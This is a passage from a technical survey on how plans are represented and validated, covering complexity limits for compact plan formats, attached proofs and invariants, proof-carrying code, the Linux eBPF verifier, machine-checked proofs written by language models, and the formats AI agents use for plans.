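| Storage | 18 | 21 | 20 |

Blind search solved every rovers problem, but its plans were on average 53 per cent longer than the shortest plan any method found.

The output is an explicit plan, which is easy to validate. If the extra actions are left in, validating the plan against the translated problem also confirms that the plan follows the program. This checks only one execution of the program, so it does not show that every execution reaches the goal.

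### Programs in unpredictable environments

Recent work divides a program's choices between an agent and its environment. In *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, Hofmann and Claßen (2024) look for a policy that makes the agent's choices so that the program satisfies a temporal property whatever the environment does. The policy needs only one good option for each of the agent's choices, but it must handle every option open to the environment. They use C2, ground actions and acyclic theories.

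The method builds a finite graph from the types of starting states, the effects so far, the rest of the program and the parts of the property still to be satisfied. It then searches backwards for a strategy that always leads to success. The same graph can be used for verification, because every execution has the property if and only if the property is satisfied at every reachable point where the program may end.

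In one test domain, the environment leaves dirty dishes in rooms for a robot to collect. In the other, a robot moves boxes between shelves and may accidentally drop one. A box holds an unknown number of objects, some of which may be fragile, but the robot can protect them with bubble wrap. The times, measured on a laptop processor, include both building the graph and finding the policy:

| Problem | Nodes in the graph | Time in seconds |
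|---|---|---|
| 1 room, 1 dish | 22 | 2.6 |
| 1 room, 2 dishes | 150 | 155.4 |
| 2 rooms, 1 dish | 109 | 69.0 |
| 3 rooms, 1 dish | 483 | 1,885.7 |
| 1 box | 162 | 11.8 |
| 2 boxes | 7,584 | 13,328.9 |

With one room and three dishes, or two rooms and two dishes, the program exceeded its two-hour limit. With three boxes, it exceeded a four-hour limit. Hofmann and Claßen attribute part of the difficulty to symmetry, since the method considers every order of handling the boxes even though the order makes no difference. These problems are tiny, but each box result covers every possible number of objects in the boxes, which is more than testing could cover.

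*Strategic Reasoning over Golog Programs in the Nondeterministic Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli, 2026) presents a procedure for finding strategies that is not restricted to a decidable fragment. Any strategy it returns is guaranteed to work, but it may fail to find one that exists. A later paper by De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) limits the world to a finite set of true-or-false facts, and its procedures always find a strategy if there is one. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) notes that the richer decidable fragments lack both implementations and benchmarks.

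## Why no format is both short and easy to check for every problem

Explicit plans are easy to validate but can be exponentially long. The rule "take the possible action with the lowest number" is always short, but validating it is PSPACE-complete. Macro plans are both short and easy to validate for some problems, such as the binary counter and the Tower of Hanoi. Bäckström and Jonsson proved in 2012 that no format can be both short and easy to validate for every solvable problem, unless complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are equal.

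Shortness alone is easy to achieve. Bäckström and colleagues note that a planning problem stored together with a program for solving it is a short description of a plan for any solvable problem. However, validating this description requires finding out whether the problem is solvable, which is as hard as planning itself.

### The trade-off theorem

Let R be any format, and make two assumptions about it:

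- For some fixed polynomial q, every solvable STRIPS problem p has a valid plan whose description in R has at most $q(\|p\|)$ bits.
- Validating plans in R belongs to some complexity class C.

The following procedure then decides whether a problem p has a plan:

1. Guess a string of at most $q(\|p\|)$ bits.
2. Validate it as a plan for p, and answer "yes" if it is valid.

As usual for NP, the answer counts as "yes" if at least one guess succeeds. If p is solvable, some string describes a valid plan, so some guess succeeds. If p is unsolvable, every guess fails, because a validator accepts only valid plans. Plan existence therefore belongs to "NP with help from C", written $\mathrm{NP}^C$, which contains the problems that a guessing algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it gets immediate answers to questions in C. Since plan existence is PSPACE-complete,

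$$\mathrm{PSPACE} \subseteq \mathrm{NP}^C.$$

Suppose first that C = P. Help from P adds nothing to NP, so PSPACE would lie within NP and therefore equal it. Strangely, every unsolvable planning problem would then have a short, easily checked proof of this. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) had already proved the case C = P in *Limits for Compact Representations of Plans*. The general theorem also allows the validator to guess, so attaching a short proof to each plan does not avoid the conclusion.

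If C = Pi-2-p, as for lookup procedures and automaton plans, the question becomes "is there a description such that, for every x, some y makes a quick check succeed?" Questions of this form make up the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, so PSPACE would equal that level and the hierarchy would collapse.

If C = PSPACE, the theorem has no consequences, because NP with a PSPACE oracle equals PSPACE. So the theorem does not rule out that every solvable problem has a short sequential-access representation.

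Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) point out in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* that if NP and PSPACE differ, there must be infinitely many solvable problems for which all evidence of solvability is either long or hard to check. If there were only finitely many, an algorithm could store their answers in a table.

A shared library does not remove the limit either, even if each set of actions has its own polynomial-size library of macros or other hints that every plan for a problem with those actions may use. A result by Bäckström and Jonsson on translating planning problems into NP covers this case. Their proof uses a planning problem with a fact for every possible three-literal clause on $n$ variables. Each fact is true if its clause is in a given formula. A binary counter runs through all truth assignments. Before each increment, and once more at the end, the plan must take an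 action that identifies a clause of the formula that is false under the current assignment. The goal is therefore reachable exactly if no assignment satisfies the formula.

The actions in this problem depend only on $n$, and the formula affects only the starting state, so one library would serve all formulas on $n$ variables. If the library made short, easily validated plans possible, every unsatisfiable formula would have short evidence that it is unsatisfiable. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its third level, by a theorem of Yap. The collapse would follow even if no algorithm could compute the library.

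### Most plans have no short description

The trade-off theorem is about finding one short plan for each problem. If the aim is to describe a particular plan, a simple counting argument gives a stronger limit without any assumption about complexity classes.

Take the binary counter with $n$ digits and add a fact $y$. Replace each action $a_i$ with two versions that change the digits in the same way, one of which also makes $y$ false while the other makes it true. The goal still concerns only the digits. Every plan has $2^n - 1$ steps and a free choice between two actions at each step, so this problem with $n + 1$ facts has

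$$2^{2^n - 1}$$

plans, all of them shortest plans. There are only $2^{b+1} - 1$ strings of at most $b$ bits, and each string describes at most one plan. The fraction of plans with a description of at most $b$ bits is therefore less than $2^{\,b + 2 - 2^n}$. If $b$ is a polynomial in $n$, this fraction approaches 0 as $n$ grows.

For $n = 20$, the problem has 21 facts and its actions have 880 preconditions and effects in total, but each plan has 1,048,575 steps. Even a format that allows descriptions of up to a million bits can describe fewer than one in $2^{48{,}574}$ of these plans. The argument applies to every possible format. This kind of argument goes back to Claude Shannon, and Liberatore had earlier used it to show that some exponentially long solutions cannot be compressed.

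The 2011 paper on limits considers an archive that stores each plan as a number. To retrieve plan number 5,000, a user runs a planner that lists all shortest plans in a fixed order and takes the 5,000th. Retrieval is slow, but the archive might save disk space if people rarely need the plans again. In the example above, however, most of these numbers are about a million bits long.

This limit matters when the exact plan matters, for example when it records what a machine did. It does not prevent solving the problem, because the plan that always makes $y$ false has a short macro description. More generally, "the alphabetically first of the shortest plans" is a short description of a plan for any solvable problem. Any limit on describing just one plan per problem must therefore depend on how easily people can use or check the description.

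### The limit for lookup procedures

Bäckström and Jonsson prove that if every solvable STRIPS problem had at least one plan that could be represented by a polynomial-size lookup procedure (a random-access representation), the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This result does not depend on how hard the plan is to validate.

The proof uses the planning problem whose plan tests every list of three-literal clauses on $n$ variables. Let $m$ be the number of possible clauses. The plan has one block of steps for each of the $2^m$ lists, laid out as follows:

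- One action opens the block.
- For each of the $2^n$ assignments, one action starts a test, $m$ actions deal with the clauses, one records the result, and one moves on to the next assignment.
- One action gives the verdict, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and one moves on to the next list.

Each block therefore has $2^n(m+3) + 3$ steps, and the verdict is always the last step but one.

With three variables, there are 8 possible clauses and 256 lists. Each block has 91 steps, so the plan has 23,296 steps. If the lists are numbered from 0, the verdict on list $i$ is at step $91i + 90$. Each clause rules out exactly one of the eight assignments, so only the list with all eight clauses is unsatisfiable. That list comes last, so its verdict is at step 23,295.

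With ten variables, the planning problem has 1,939 facts, and the plan is far too long to write out. But each step number has at most 980 binary digits, so a lookup procedure could easily read it. To find out whether a formula on ten variables is satisfiable, one would calculate the number of the step that gives the answer and look up that step.

If short lookup procedures always existed, there would be one for each $n$ that quickly decides whether any given formula on $n$ variables is satisfiable. Karp and Lipton proved that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. Their proof uses statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that φ holds". A procedure that decides satisfiability can also find a suitable y, by fixing its bits one at a time and checking after each whether a solution remains. Such a statement is therefore true exactly when "there is a lookup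 procedure such that, for every x, the y it finds makes φ true". This reverses the order of "for every" and "there is", so the two kinds of statement at the second level are equally powerful, and all higher levels collapse to the second.

The proof only requires that a correct lookup procedure exists. Nobody has to find it or check it.

The proof that no format is both short and easy to check for every problem needs an assumption about complexity classes. If P and PSPACE were equal, every solvable problem would have a short lookup procedure, because polynomial memory is enough to compute any chosen step of the alphabetically first shortest plan. An unconditional proof would therefore also show that P and PSPACE differ, which is an open problem.

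### The limit for macro plans

The same limit applies to macro plans, because every short macro plan can serve as a short lookup procedure. Macro plans take polynomial time to validate, so the trade-off theorem implies that if every solvable problem had a short macro plan, NP would equal PSPACE, which is even less plausible.

For macro plans, however, one can prove the limit without any assumption. Modify the binary counter so that the plan has to read out all $n$ digits before each increment and once more at the end. Reading digit $i$ requires one action if the digit is 0 and a different one if it is 1, and extra facts force the digits to be read in order. With two digits, if $r_i^0$ and $r_i^1$ are the reading actions for digit $i$, the only plan is

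$$r_1^0, r_2^0, a_1, r_1^1, r_2^0, a_2, r_1^0, r_2^1, a_1, r_1^1, r_2^1.$$

In general, the only plan contains $2^n$ readings of $n$ actions each, and no two of them are the same.

Now consider any macro plan for this sequence, with $m$ symbols in its definitions. For each reading, look at the smallest macro expansion that contains all of it. The reading must cross a boundary between two neighbouring symbols in that macro's definition, since otherwise a smaller expansion would contain it. Take the first boundary that it crosses. This boundary and the number of actions before it, which is between 1 and $n - 1$, determine the whole reading. There are fewer than $m$ boundaries, so

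$$2^n < m(n-1).$$

For $n = 30$, the problem has 61 facts and 90 actions, but every macro plan for it needs more than 37 million symbols.

A lookup procedure for the same plan is very short. It divides $t - 1$ by $n + 1$. The quotient is the current value of the counter, and the remainder determines which digit to read or whether to increment. Lookup procedures can therefore be exponentially shorter than macro plans. This example needs no assumption about complexity classes, unlike the argument by Bäckström and colleagues, which separates the two formats by how hard they are to validate.

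### Sequential access

Bäckström and Jonsson left open whether every solvable STRIPS problem has a plan with a short sequential-access representation. The proof for lookup procedures does not apply to sequential access, because a sequential program can output the plan that tests every list of clauses.

Such programs exist for some large classes of problems, including reversible problems and those where at most one action is possible in any reachable state. If P and PSPACE were equal, every solvable problem would have such a program, because the program could quickly compute which action leads closer to the goal.

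Bäckström and Jonsson cite a result from 2000 that reactive plans cannot always be short, fast and correct if they must work from every state from which the goal is reachable. Liberatore proved a similar limit for short functions that map each state of a plan to the next. Neither result settles the question for sequential programs, which start from one known state and can store information as they run. Later work by Bäckström and Jonsson's group compares sequential access with other formats, but the original question still appears to be open.

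### Total work and complexity class

Writing a plan in a shorter format puts validation in a harder complexity class, but it usually doesn't increase the total work. If a format returns each action quickly, a validator can unroll the plan and check each action as it appears. This takes the same work as checking the explicit plan, plus the work of producing the actions, which writing the explicit plan would also have required.

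The table compares three ways of writing the plan for a 30-digit binary counter. An operation is a test or change of a single fact.

| Form | Length of the plan as written | Work to validate |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit plan | 1,073,741,823 actions | about 4.3 billion operations |
| "Find the lowest false digit i and take $a_i$" | one sentence | about 6.4 billion operations |
| Macro plan | 88 symbols | 58 joins of short summaries |

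Validating the reactive rule takes about 2.1 billion extra operations in total to find the lowest false digit at each step. The validator for the explicit plan must instead read a list of about 670 megabytes, even at five bits per action. The amount of work is similar, but the two forms fall into different complexity classes because the rule is a much smaller input.

Bäckström and Jonsson use this effect by writing the permitted plan length in tally marks. If checking a single step belongs to class C, deciding whether a plan of that length exists is complete for $\mathrm{NP}^C$. Without the tally marks, plan existence is PSPACE-complete both when each step can be checked in polynomial time and when checking a step is itself PSPACE-complete, so the usual classification does not distinguish between these cases.

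Of the three, only the macro plan saves the validator work, because the validator doesn't go through the individual steps. Macros can also save the planner work, as in Jonsson's algorithm, which solves the Tower of Hanoi.

A short format can make validation harder when a plan is too long to write out. Nobody could submit an explicit plan with $10^{100}$ steps, because its author would have to write out every step first. But anyone can submit a rule that may take that many steps to reach the goal, and a validator may have no practical way to check it. Comparing a short format with an explicit plan also requires a single explicit plan, so the comparison does not apply to policies for many starting states or to generalised plans.

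### Plans that are correct by construction

Bäckström and Jonsson point out that the trade-off theorem is irrelevant if the way a plan was made guarantees that it is correct, because then no one has to check it.

The example adds a second way to reach the goal to the problem about unsatisfiable formulas. The first action commits the plan to showing either that the formula is satisfiable or that it is not. In the first case, the plan sets the variables and then identifies a true literal in each clause. In the second, it goes through every assignment and identifies a clause that the assignment makes false. Exactly one of these is possible, so the problem always has a plan.

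For an unsatisfiable formula with 20 variables, the plan has 2,097,153 steps. A fixed program can still produce any step quickly if it has 21 bits of information about the formula. One bit records whether the formula is satisfiable, and if it is, the other 20 give a satisfying assignment.

These bits exist for every formula, but they may be hard to find. If a single fast procedure returned the first action of some plan for every solvable problem, we could use it to decide quickly whether any formula is satisfiable, so P would equal NP.

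Someone who has already run a reliable solver on the formula can write down the bits and knows that the plan will work. Someone who receives only those same bits has to validate the plan. This is easy if the bits contain a satisfying assignment, but if the first bit means "unsatisfiable", checking it is a coNP-complete problem.

The guarantee depends on both the method and its implementation. A bug in the solver could produce the wrong first bit and make the plan fail. Even a reliable method cannot overcome the limits on lookup procedures and macro plans. For some problems, these short descriptions do not exist, or would exist only if the polynomial hierarchy collapsed.

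## Checking with help: attached proofs and restricted languages

A plan's author often knows why it works, and including that explanation with the plan may leave the validator much less to do. Computer scientists call such extra information a certificate. One can also restrict the language so that authors can only submit plans that a fairly simple checker can handle.

### Plans that must follow a task hierarchy

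In hierarchical task network planning, a plan must not only reach the goal but also arise from breaking down given tasks by prescribed methods. For example, "deliver the parcel" might break down into "collect the parcel" and "take it to the customer". A method can fix the order of the smaller tasks or leave it partly open. Lin and colleagues show how the complexity of validation depends on the hierarchy:

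| Hierarchy | Validating an action list |
|---|---|
| Ground (no variables) | NP-complete |
| Ground, with all tasks in a fixed order | polynomial time |
| With variables | PSPACE-hard, and in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

The ground case is NP-complete even when no tasks are left to break down. Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024), in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, prove this for separate chains of actions that have no preconditions or effects. Suppose ten workers each have ten jobs to do in a fixed order, and every job is either "lift" or "lower". The plan is a list of 100 lifts and lowers, and the validator must decide whether interleaving the workers' lists, with each kept in order, could produce it. The ten lists can be interleaved in about $2.4 \times 10^{92}$ ways.

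With only two workers, the question is easy. The validator reads through the plan and tracks how far each worker could have got, which gives at most $11 \times 11 = 121$ combinations. For ten workers there are $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion. Brand and colleagues show that validation takes polynomial time for any fixed number of chains, but that the exponent probably has to grow with the number of chains. If the jobs have no required order, the validator only needs to count them.

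When every method fixes the order of its tasks, the hierarchy is a context-free grammar. A macro plan is also a grammar, but it has only one rule for each name, whereas a task can have several methods, so the validator has to find out which methods could have produced the plan. Standard parsing algorithms do this in polynomial time by working out which tasks could have produced each stretch of consecutive actions, starting with the shortest. A plan with 100 actions has only 5,050 such stretches.

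The validator can skip all of this work if the plan comes with a record of how the tasks were broken down. The record lists which method the author applied to each task and which step of the plan carries out each resulting action. The validator confirms that every entry matches a method and that the steps respect the required order. In the example with ten workers, the record is a list of 100 names, and the validator only has to keep track of one position for each worker. For ground hierarchies, a polynomial-size record is always enough, as long as it shows only once how a given kind of task can break down into nothing.

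With variables, the record can be exponentially longer than the plan. Lin and colleagues show this hierarchy's difficulty by hiding an entire STRIPS problem in it. A single task has the current state as its arguments, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and each STRIPS action becomes a method that replaces this task with one for the next state. In their example, the task changes as follows:

$$State(1,0,0) \to State(0,0,1) \to State(1,0,1) \to State(0,1,1).$$

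A last method turns the final task into three actions, without preconditions or effects, that represent the values of the facts. The goal is that the second fact is true, so the plan to validate is "any value, true, any value". To decide whether these actions can arise from the first task, the validator has to find out whether the STRIPS problem has a plan.

If the hidden problem is the 30-digit binary counter, the action list has 30 entries, but the record has more than a billion. Checking the record still takes a single pass. If short, easily checked evidence always existed, NP would equal PSPACE.

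### Invariants and termination measures

A certificate for a loop usually contains an invariant and a termination measure. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start of every pass. A termination measure is a whole number that is never negative and becomes smaller with every pass. To confirm that the plan is valid, a checker has to establish three things:

1. The invariant is true in the starting state.
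2. If the invariant is true and the loop continues, the next pass is possible. It makes the measure smaller and leaves the invariant true.
3. If the invariant is true and the loop ends, the goal holds.

The loop must then end, because a non-negative whole number cannot keep falling forever.

As an example, add a lamp to the three-digit binary counter. Action $a_1$ now requires the lamp to be on and switches it off. The other actions require it to be off and switch it on. At the start, all digits are 0 and the lamp is on. The goal is that all digits are 1, and the plan is:

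- While some digit is 0, find the lowest such digit $i$ and take $a_i$.

The invariant is "the lamp is on exactly when $x_1$ is 0", and the measure is 7 minus the number the digits show. A dash in the table means the digit can have either value.

| Lowest 0 | Digits before | Lamp before | Action | Digits after | Lamp after | Change in measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | – – 0 | on | $a_1$ | – – 1 | off | −1 |
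| $x_2$ | – 0 1 | off | $a_2$ | – 1 0 | on | −1 |
| $x_3$ | 0 1 1 | off | $a_3$ | 1 0 0 | on | −1 |

In each row, the invariant guarantees that the lamp is in the position the action needs, and the action makes the invariant true again. The loop ends only when all digits are 1, which is the goal. The plan is therefore valid.

Without the invariant, the checker would also have to handle the state in which all digits are 0 and the lamp is off, where $a_1$ is impossible. The plan never reaches this state, but checking one pass at a time cannot show this.

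The three rows cover all seven passes. For 100 digits, 100 similar rows would cover every pass, even though there would be far too many passes to simulate.

### The complexity of checking annotations

For a finite problem, suppose the certificate states the invariant as a propositional formula and gives one formula for each binary digit of the measure. In the example, the digits are $\neg x_3$, $\neg x_2$ and $\neg x_1$. If the certificate is wrong, a single state is enough to show it. A checker given that state can evaluate the formulas, carry out one pass and compare the results in polynomial time, if each pass is short and the plan chooses its actions quickly. Checking a certificate is therefore in coNP, whereas validating a reactive plan without one is PSPACE-complete.

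Checking a certificate can be coNP-hard even when the plan is obviously valid. Take the plan "while $g$ is false, take $a$", where $a$ has no preconditions and makes the goal $g$ true. Let the certificate consist of a measure that is 1 if $g$ is false and 0 otherwise, and the invariant "$g$ is false or φ is false", where φ is a formula about other facts. After $a$, $g$ is true, so the invariant holds only if φ is false. The certificate is therefore correct exactly if no assignment satisfies φ.

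Every valid reactive plan has a certificate, because the invariant can list the states that the plan visits and the measure can be the number of steps left. But these formulas may be exponentially long. If polynomial-size certificates always existed, a reactive plan would be valid exactly when "there is a certificate such that, for every state, a quick check succeeds". Problems of this form belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so PSPACE would be contained in that level.

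An author can make checking even easier by attaching a proof that the formulas satisfy the three conditions. The checker then only has to confirm that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones, which takes time polynomial in the proof's length. If such proofs were always short, NP would equal PSPACE, the same consequence as in the trade-off theorem.

Annotations also help with loops over unlimited quantities, where validation is undecidable in general. For the plan that transports $n$ objects one at a time, the invariant is that the truck is empty and the numbers of waiting and delivered objects add up to $n$, and the measure is the number still waiting. Checking these annotations involves only addition and comparison of whole numbers, so an algorithm can always complete the check.

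In any given proof system, some valid plans have no proof. For the earlier plans that run a counter program with a limited pile of tokens, testing on larger and larger problems eventually exposes every invalid plan. If every valid plan of this kind had a proof that an algorithm could check, one could alternate between testing larger problems and trying longer proofs. One of the two searches would always succeed, so validation would be decidable, but it is undecidable for these plans.

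### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the idea of attached proofs to programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, where a faulty program can crash the whole machine. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, gives the details of the method:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which specifies the permitted operations and what must be true before and after the program runs.
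2. The sender annotates the program's loops with invariants.
3. A procedure computes a logical formula from the program and its annotations. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The sender proves the formula and sends the proof with the program.
5. The receiver computes the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes it.

The procedure in step 3 works backwards through the program, much like regression in Golog. For example, an instruction that reads from memory adds the requirement that the policy permit reading that address. Each loop contains an invariant, so one pass through the program is enough, no matter how many times each loop runs.

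Necula's example is a hand-optimised machine program that adds up the numbers in a list. One register holds the rest of the list and another holds the running total. The invariant is that the first register holds a properly formed list and the second an integer. The resulting formula has one part for entering the loop and another for a pass through the loop and the exit. The first part is trivial because the program received a list and the total starts at the integer 0.

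The receiver does not have to trust the sender or know how the sender found the proof. If someone changes the program in transit, the proof will usually no longer match it. If the proof still matches, the changed program is also safe. The receiver must still trust the procedure that computes the formula, the proof checker and the safety policy. The proof also assumes that the processor behaves as the rules describe.

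Necula's theorem guarantees that the program reads only permitted addresses and that its result is of the right kind if it ends, but not that it ends. A plan that loops forever could pass an equivalent check, so a proof that a plan is valid also needs a termination measure. Invariants may also be harder to find for plans. For policies about data types, Necula can generally obtain the invariant by listing the type of each register in use, but a plan's invariant has to describe how the plan reaches its goal.

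### Proof-carrying plans

*Proof-Carrying Plans*, by Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues, applies the idea to planning. It uses Agda, a programming language whose types can express logical statements, so its type checker can also check proofs. A plan's type specifies what must be true before the plan runs and what will be true afterwards. A plan is valid if it has the type "from this starting state to this goal".

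In their example, blocks a, b and c are on a table, and the goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. The plan is to pick up b, put it on c, pick up a and put it on b. To pick up b, the robot's hand must be empty, and b must be on the table with nothing on it. The proof shows that the starting state contains these three facts. It then computes the next state and does the same for the next action, until the final state contains the goal.

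In *Proof-Carrying Plans*, Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020) develop this into a logic with a rule for joining plans and another for adding facts that a plan doesn't affect. They prove in Agda that the logic agrees with the usual definition of planning. Their software translates PDDL plans into Agda proofs and can turn a proved plan into an executable program for a robot.

These proofs do not make validation faster. Both systems treat a plan as a list of actions, which a validator can already check by simulation, and the proof goes through the same steps. The proofs mainly increase confidence in the checking, because a small, general-purpose proof checker replaces a specialised validator. Hill and colleagues point out that no mainstream planner had been fully verified. Someone who receives a plan with a proof still has to trust Agda, the translation from PDDL and the description of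 the actions. If the robot runs the extracted program, the compiler also has to be correct.

Attached proofs would save more work for plans with loops or rules, because simulating such plans can take exponentially many steps. Both papers' formats would first need to be extended with invariants and termination measures.

### A restricted language in the Linux kernel

Linux also lets users run their own programs inside the kernel, without requiring proofs. The programs must be written in a restricted language, eBPF, and the kernel analyses each one before running it. Developers use eBPF, for example, to filter network traffic and monitor the system. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), eBPF has been part of Linux since version 3.18, released in December 2014.

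The kernel's verifier analyses the programs. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, it rejects programs that might run forever, read memory they aren't allowed to, use uninitialised memory or cause a deadlock. It also rejects programs that contain unreachable instructions, even though these would never run.

The verifier simulates the program along every possible path. The input isn't available until the program runs, so the verifier stores a range of possible values for each register. Suppose a register's range is 10 to 30, and the program branches on whether its value is greater than 20. The verifier then checks one branch with the range 10 to 20 and the other with 21 to 30.

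The number of paths can grow exponentially. Twenty independent branches in a row give 1,048,576 paths, although the verifier can skip a path if it has already examined an equivalent situation. To limit its work, it stops after simulating a fixed number of instructions. Until Linux 5.2, programs could have at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier simulated at most about 128,000. Both limits then rose to one million. According to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023), the 4,096 limit still applies to users without special privileges.

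The rules for loops have changed several times:

- **Before Linux 5.3**, the verifier rejected every program with a loop. Programmers had the compiler write out each pass separately, which made programs longer and was not always possible.
- **Since Linux 5.3**, it has accepted loops if it can simulate them to the end. A loop with 100 passes and a body of 20 instructions uses at least 2,000 instructions of the allowance.
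- **Since Linux 5.17**, programs have also been able to hand a loop body to a kernel function that runs it a limited number of times. *Loops and Iterators in eBPF* gives the maximum as about 8 million passes, and explains that the verifier does not have to simulate each one.

The verifier rejects many harmless programs. An ordinary loop with 100,000 passes and 20 instructions per pass would exceed the limit, even if it obviously ends. The verifier can also lose information by storing a separate range for each register. Suppose $a$ is between 0 and 10, and $b = 10 - a$. Then $a + b$ is always 10, but the verifier can only compute from the two ranges that the sum is between 0 and 20. It will therefore reject a program that uses this sum as an index into a 16-entry table.

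Programmers often have to rewrite correct programs until the verifier accepts them. They can, for example, split a program into several, each with its own allowance. Since Linux 5.6, the verifier can also check some functions once, without assumptions about their arguments, instead of at every call, much like a validator that summarises each macro once.

A checker that does so much analysis can itself contain serious errors. In 2020, Manfred Paul exploited a mistake in how the verifier calculated ranges for 32-bit numbers to gain full control of a Linux system from an ordinary user account. Another error affected loops that a kernel function runs. The verifier originally checked the loop body only from the state before the first pass, in effect without an invariant, so a program could store an invalid address in its first pass and use it in the second. Kernel developers fixed this in 2023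 by making the verifier treat the body as code that may run any number of times.

eBPF is easier for programmers than proof-carrying code because they do not have to write proofs. But the kernel has to trust a verifier that is much more complicated than a proof checker, and programmers have to avoid correct programs that the verifier cannot prove safe. The verifier checks only that a program is safe, not that it does what its author intended. Validating a plan this way would also require checking that the goal holds at the end of every path.

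### The cost of machine-checked proofs

Proof-carrying code never became as widespread as eBPF, probably in part because proofs used to take a lot of work to write. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) states that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. The seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years to verify. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, automates much of the proof, but programmers often still have to supply invariants and termination measures.

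Language models have greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that they are well suited to this task because their mistakes do little harm, since the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, needed four person-weeks for one proof in July 2025, and now expects that AI agents could do more than 95 per cent of such work.

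Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest example for ordinary software. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Anthropic's model Claude write proofs for 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing tests that run a library on random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each test into a statement that the library doesn't crash on any input up to a certain size. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covers 239 test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes. The proof checker Rocq confirmed every proof. Claude also found and repaired bugs.

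The proofs show that the test programs end normally, without a crash or memory error, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux system. They do not show that the libraries compute the right results, or that library code not covered by the tests is free of bugs.

Some proofs in mathematics are much longer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a 13-million-line proof that Claude wrote in 11 days in the proof language Lean. A team of agents produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write. Smaller projects need no special resources. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) used an ordinary subscription to formalise a recent result in financial mathematics. The proof took three weeks and ran to more than 100,000 lines. Traytel is an expert in proof software but knew little about the subject.

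People can trust such a proof without reading 100,000 lines, but someone still has to check that the statement it proves means what it should. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this check has become the main difficulty. If a language model writes both the statement and the proof, it may correctly prove the wrong statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic could compare the statement with one already in Lean's mathematical library.

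Plan validation has a similar advantage, because the statement always has the form "this plan is valid for this problem". People have to check a formal definition of a valid plan, such as Abdulaziz and Lammich's, only once, though they still have to check each problem file.

The software around a proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The proof did not cover the software that runs compiled Lean programs, and the tests found a memory error there.

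## What format AI planners should be required to use

An organisation that lets an AI system act on its behalf can require each plan to be in a particular format. A strict format lets a checker establish more about a plan before the system acts, but it may also rule out useful plans. How many it would rule out depends partly on how AI systems write plans today.

### Formats in current use

Language models write plans as prose, tool calls, formal lists of actions, or code. A tool is a function that a developer makes available to the model, such as one that searches a database or deletes a file.

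A validator can't execute prose, so it can only check prose indirectly. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (Stein, Hodel and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote strategies in pseudocode, which is prose laid out like a program. To test a strategy, a model followed it to write an action list for a small problem, and the validator VAL checked the list. One strategy loaded a package onto an aeroplane without first unloading it from its truck. VAL rejected the resulting action list, and the model identified the missing step. A rejection doesn't always mean that the strategy is wrong, because the model may have followed a correct strategy badly.

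Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools, often make one or a few tool calls, read the results and then choose the next. In such a run, the full list of calls exists only at the end. It looks like an explicit plan, but a checker could only have examined the calls as the agent made them.

Formal action lists are common in planning research, and Corrêa and colleagues required the language models they tested to write them. The models solved fewer tasks when the problem descriptions contained only meaningless names, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was still competitive with the best conventional planners. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models working alone with a system that uses the planning language PDDL. With GPT-5.4, the PDDL system solved every problem in three of four test sets and over 90 per cent in the fourth, while the model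 alone did much worse. With Gemini 3 Flash, both methods averaged about 97 per cent, so some models gain little from using PDDL on these problems.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made an influential early case for code. It proposed replacing single tool calls with CodeAct, in which the model writes Python that can call several tools and pass results from one to another. An interpreter runs the code, and the model can revise its approach after seeing the output. Across 17 language models, success rates were up to 20 per cent higher with CodeAct than with calls written as plain text or in JSON, a standard format for structured data.

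### What the laboratories measured

The large AI companies now offer the same idea as a standard feature. *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)* (Navid, 2025) introduced Anthropic's version, in which the model writes Python. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced one that uses JavaScript.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees stayed within their budgets. A model that calls the tools directly makes 20 requests and reads thousands of expense items. If the model writes a script instead, the script makes all 20 requests and returns only the employees who overspent.

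The table gives Anthropic's measurements and one from the financial research company Rogo, which OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) quotes. Companies charge by the token for using a model.

| Task | Quality with code | Cost with code |
|---|---|---|
| Web research (two benchmarks) | 11 per cent better on average | 24 per cent fewer input tokens |
| Project management with 75 tools | unchanged | about 38 per cent fewer billed input tokens |
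| Customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms | unchanged | about 8 per cent higher |
| Financial research (Rogo) | unchanged | 21 per cent fewer input tokens |

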